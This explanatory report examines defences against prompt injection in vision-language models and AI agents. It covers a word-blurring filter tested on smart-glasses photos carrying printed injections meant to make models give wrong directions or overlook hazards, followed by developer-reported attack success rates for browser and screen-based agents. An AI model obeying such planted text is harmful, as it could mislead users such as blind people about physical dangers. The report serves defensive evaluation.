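TaCo-Guard's blurring targets words, so it can stop attacks that ordinary denoising leaves intact. Li and colleagues tested it on 12 models with photographs taken through Meta's smart glasses. The printed text was meant to make the model refuse to help, give a wrong direction, overlook a hazard such as stairs, or produce offensive or biased descriptions. The table shows attack success on two of the more dangerous tasks, before and after filtering.

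| Model | Wrong direction | Overlooked hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% → 12% | 100% → 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23% → 0% | 88% → 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54% → 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 62% → 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 62% → 23% |

These are large reductions, but the samples are small. Most of the percentages are multiples of 1/26, which suggests about 26 photographs per task, so Claude's remaining 23% would be six photographs. For a blind user who asks whether the way ahead is clear, even one such failure could cause a fall. The filter made little or no difference in a few other cases. For example, attacks meant to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe an event negatively succeeded 19% of the time without the filter and 15% with it.

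Li and colleagues describe the system as a prototype. They expect little harm to ordinary use because the filter blurs selectively, but they give no measurements of this. A scorer could wrongly flag a warning that the user needs to know about, such as "do not use this exit", as an attack. An attacker might also word an injection to score below 0.7, and checking for this would require an adaptive test. The wearer can't always provide a second check, because the team also used text in languages the wearer may not read and fluorescent ink that is invisible in normal light.

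### What developers disclose

The main evidence on complete commercial systems comes from the developers' own reports. Anthropic tested Claude as a browser agent against an adaptive automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment.

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
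| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded. The original safeguards barely helped, but the improved ones stopped more than four fifths of the attacks that would have worked on the model alone. Defences outside a model can therefore help substantially, even against an adaptive attacker. However, the safeguards were tested together, so the results can't show whether a mutation check, denoising or a protective prompt contributed.

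Agents that operate a whole graphical interface have been harder to protect. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's safety tests. Against a screen-based agent without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the attack never succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards.

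If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the screen-based success rate after 200 attempts would be practically 100%. Attempts evidently almost always fail in some situations and succeed quickly in others.

Newer models resist injections better by themselves. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios, though the true rate for similar scenarios could still be about 2%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. A filter has less to stop when the model already ignores nearly all injections, so its false alarms are harder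 to justify.

Anthropic discloses a protective prompt, though not one specifically for images. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, improved the handling of harmful requests in single questions and longer conversations. It reported the same for Opus 5. The Fable 5.1 card also describes separate classifiers that block risky cybersecurity requests, and Anthropic accepts that they will block some harmless ones for now. Commercial developers evidently tolerate false alarms when they consider the possible harm serious enough.

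OpenAI found the same difference between chat and agents when it tested GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), injections typed directly into the chat rarely worked, but those that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often. Agents receive web pages and screenshots in this second way.
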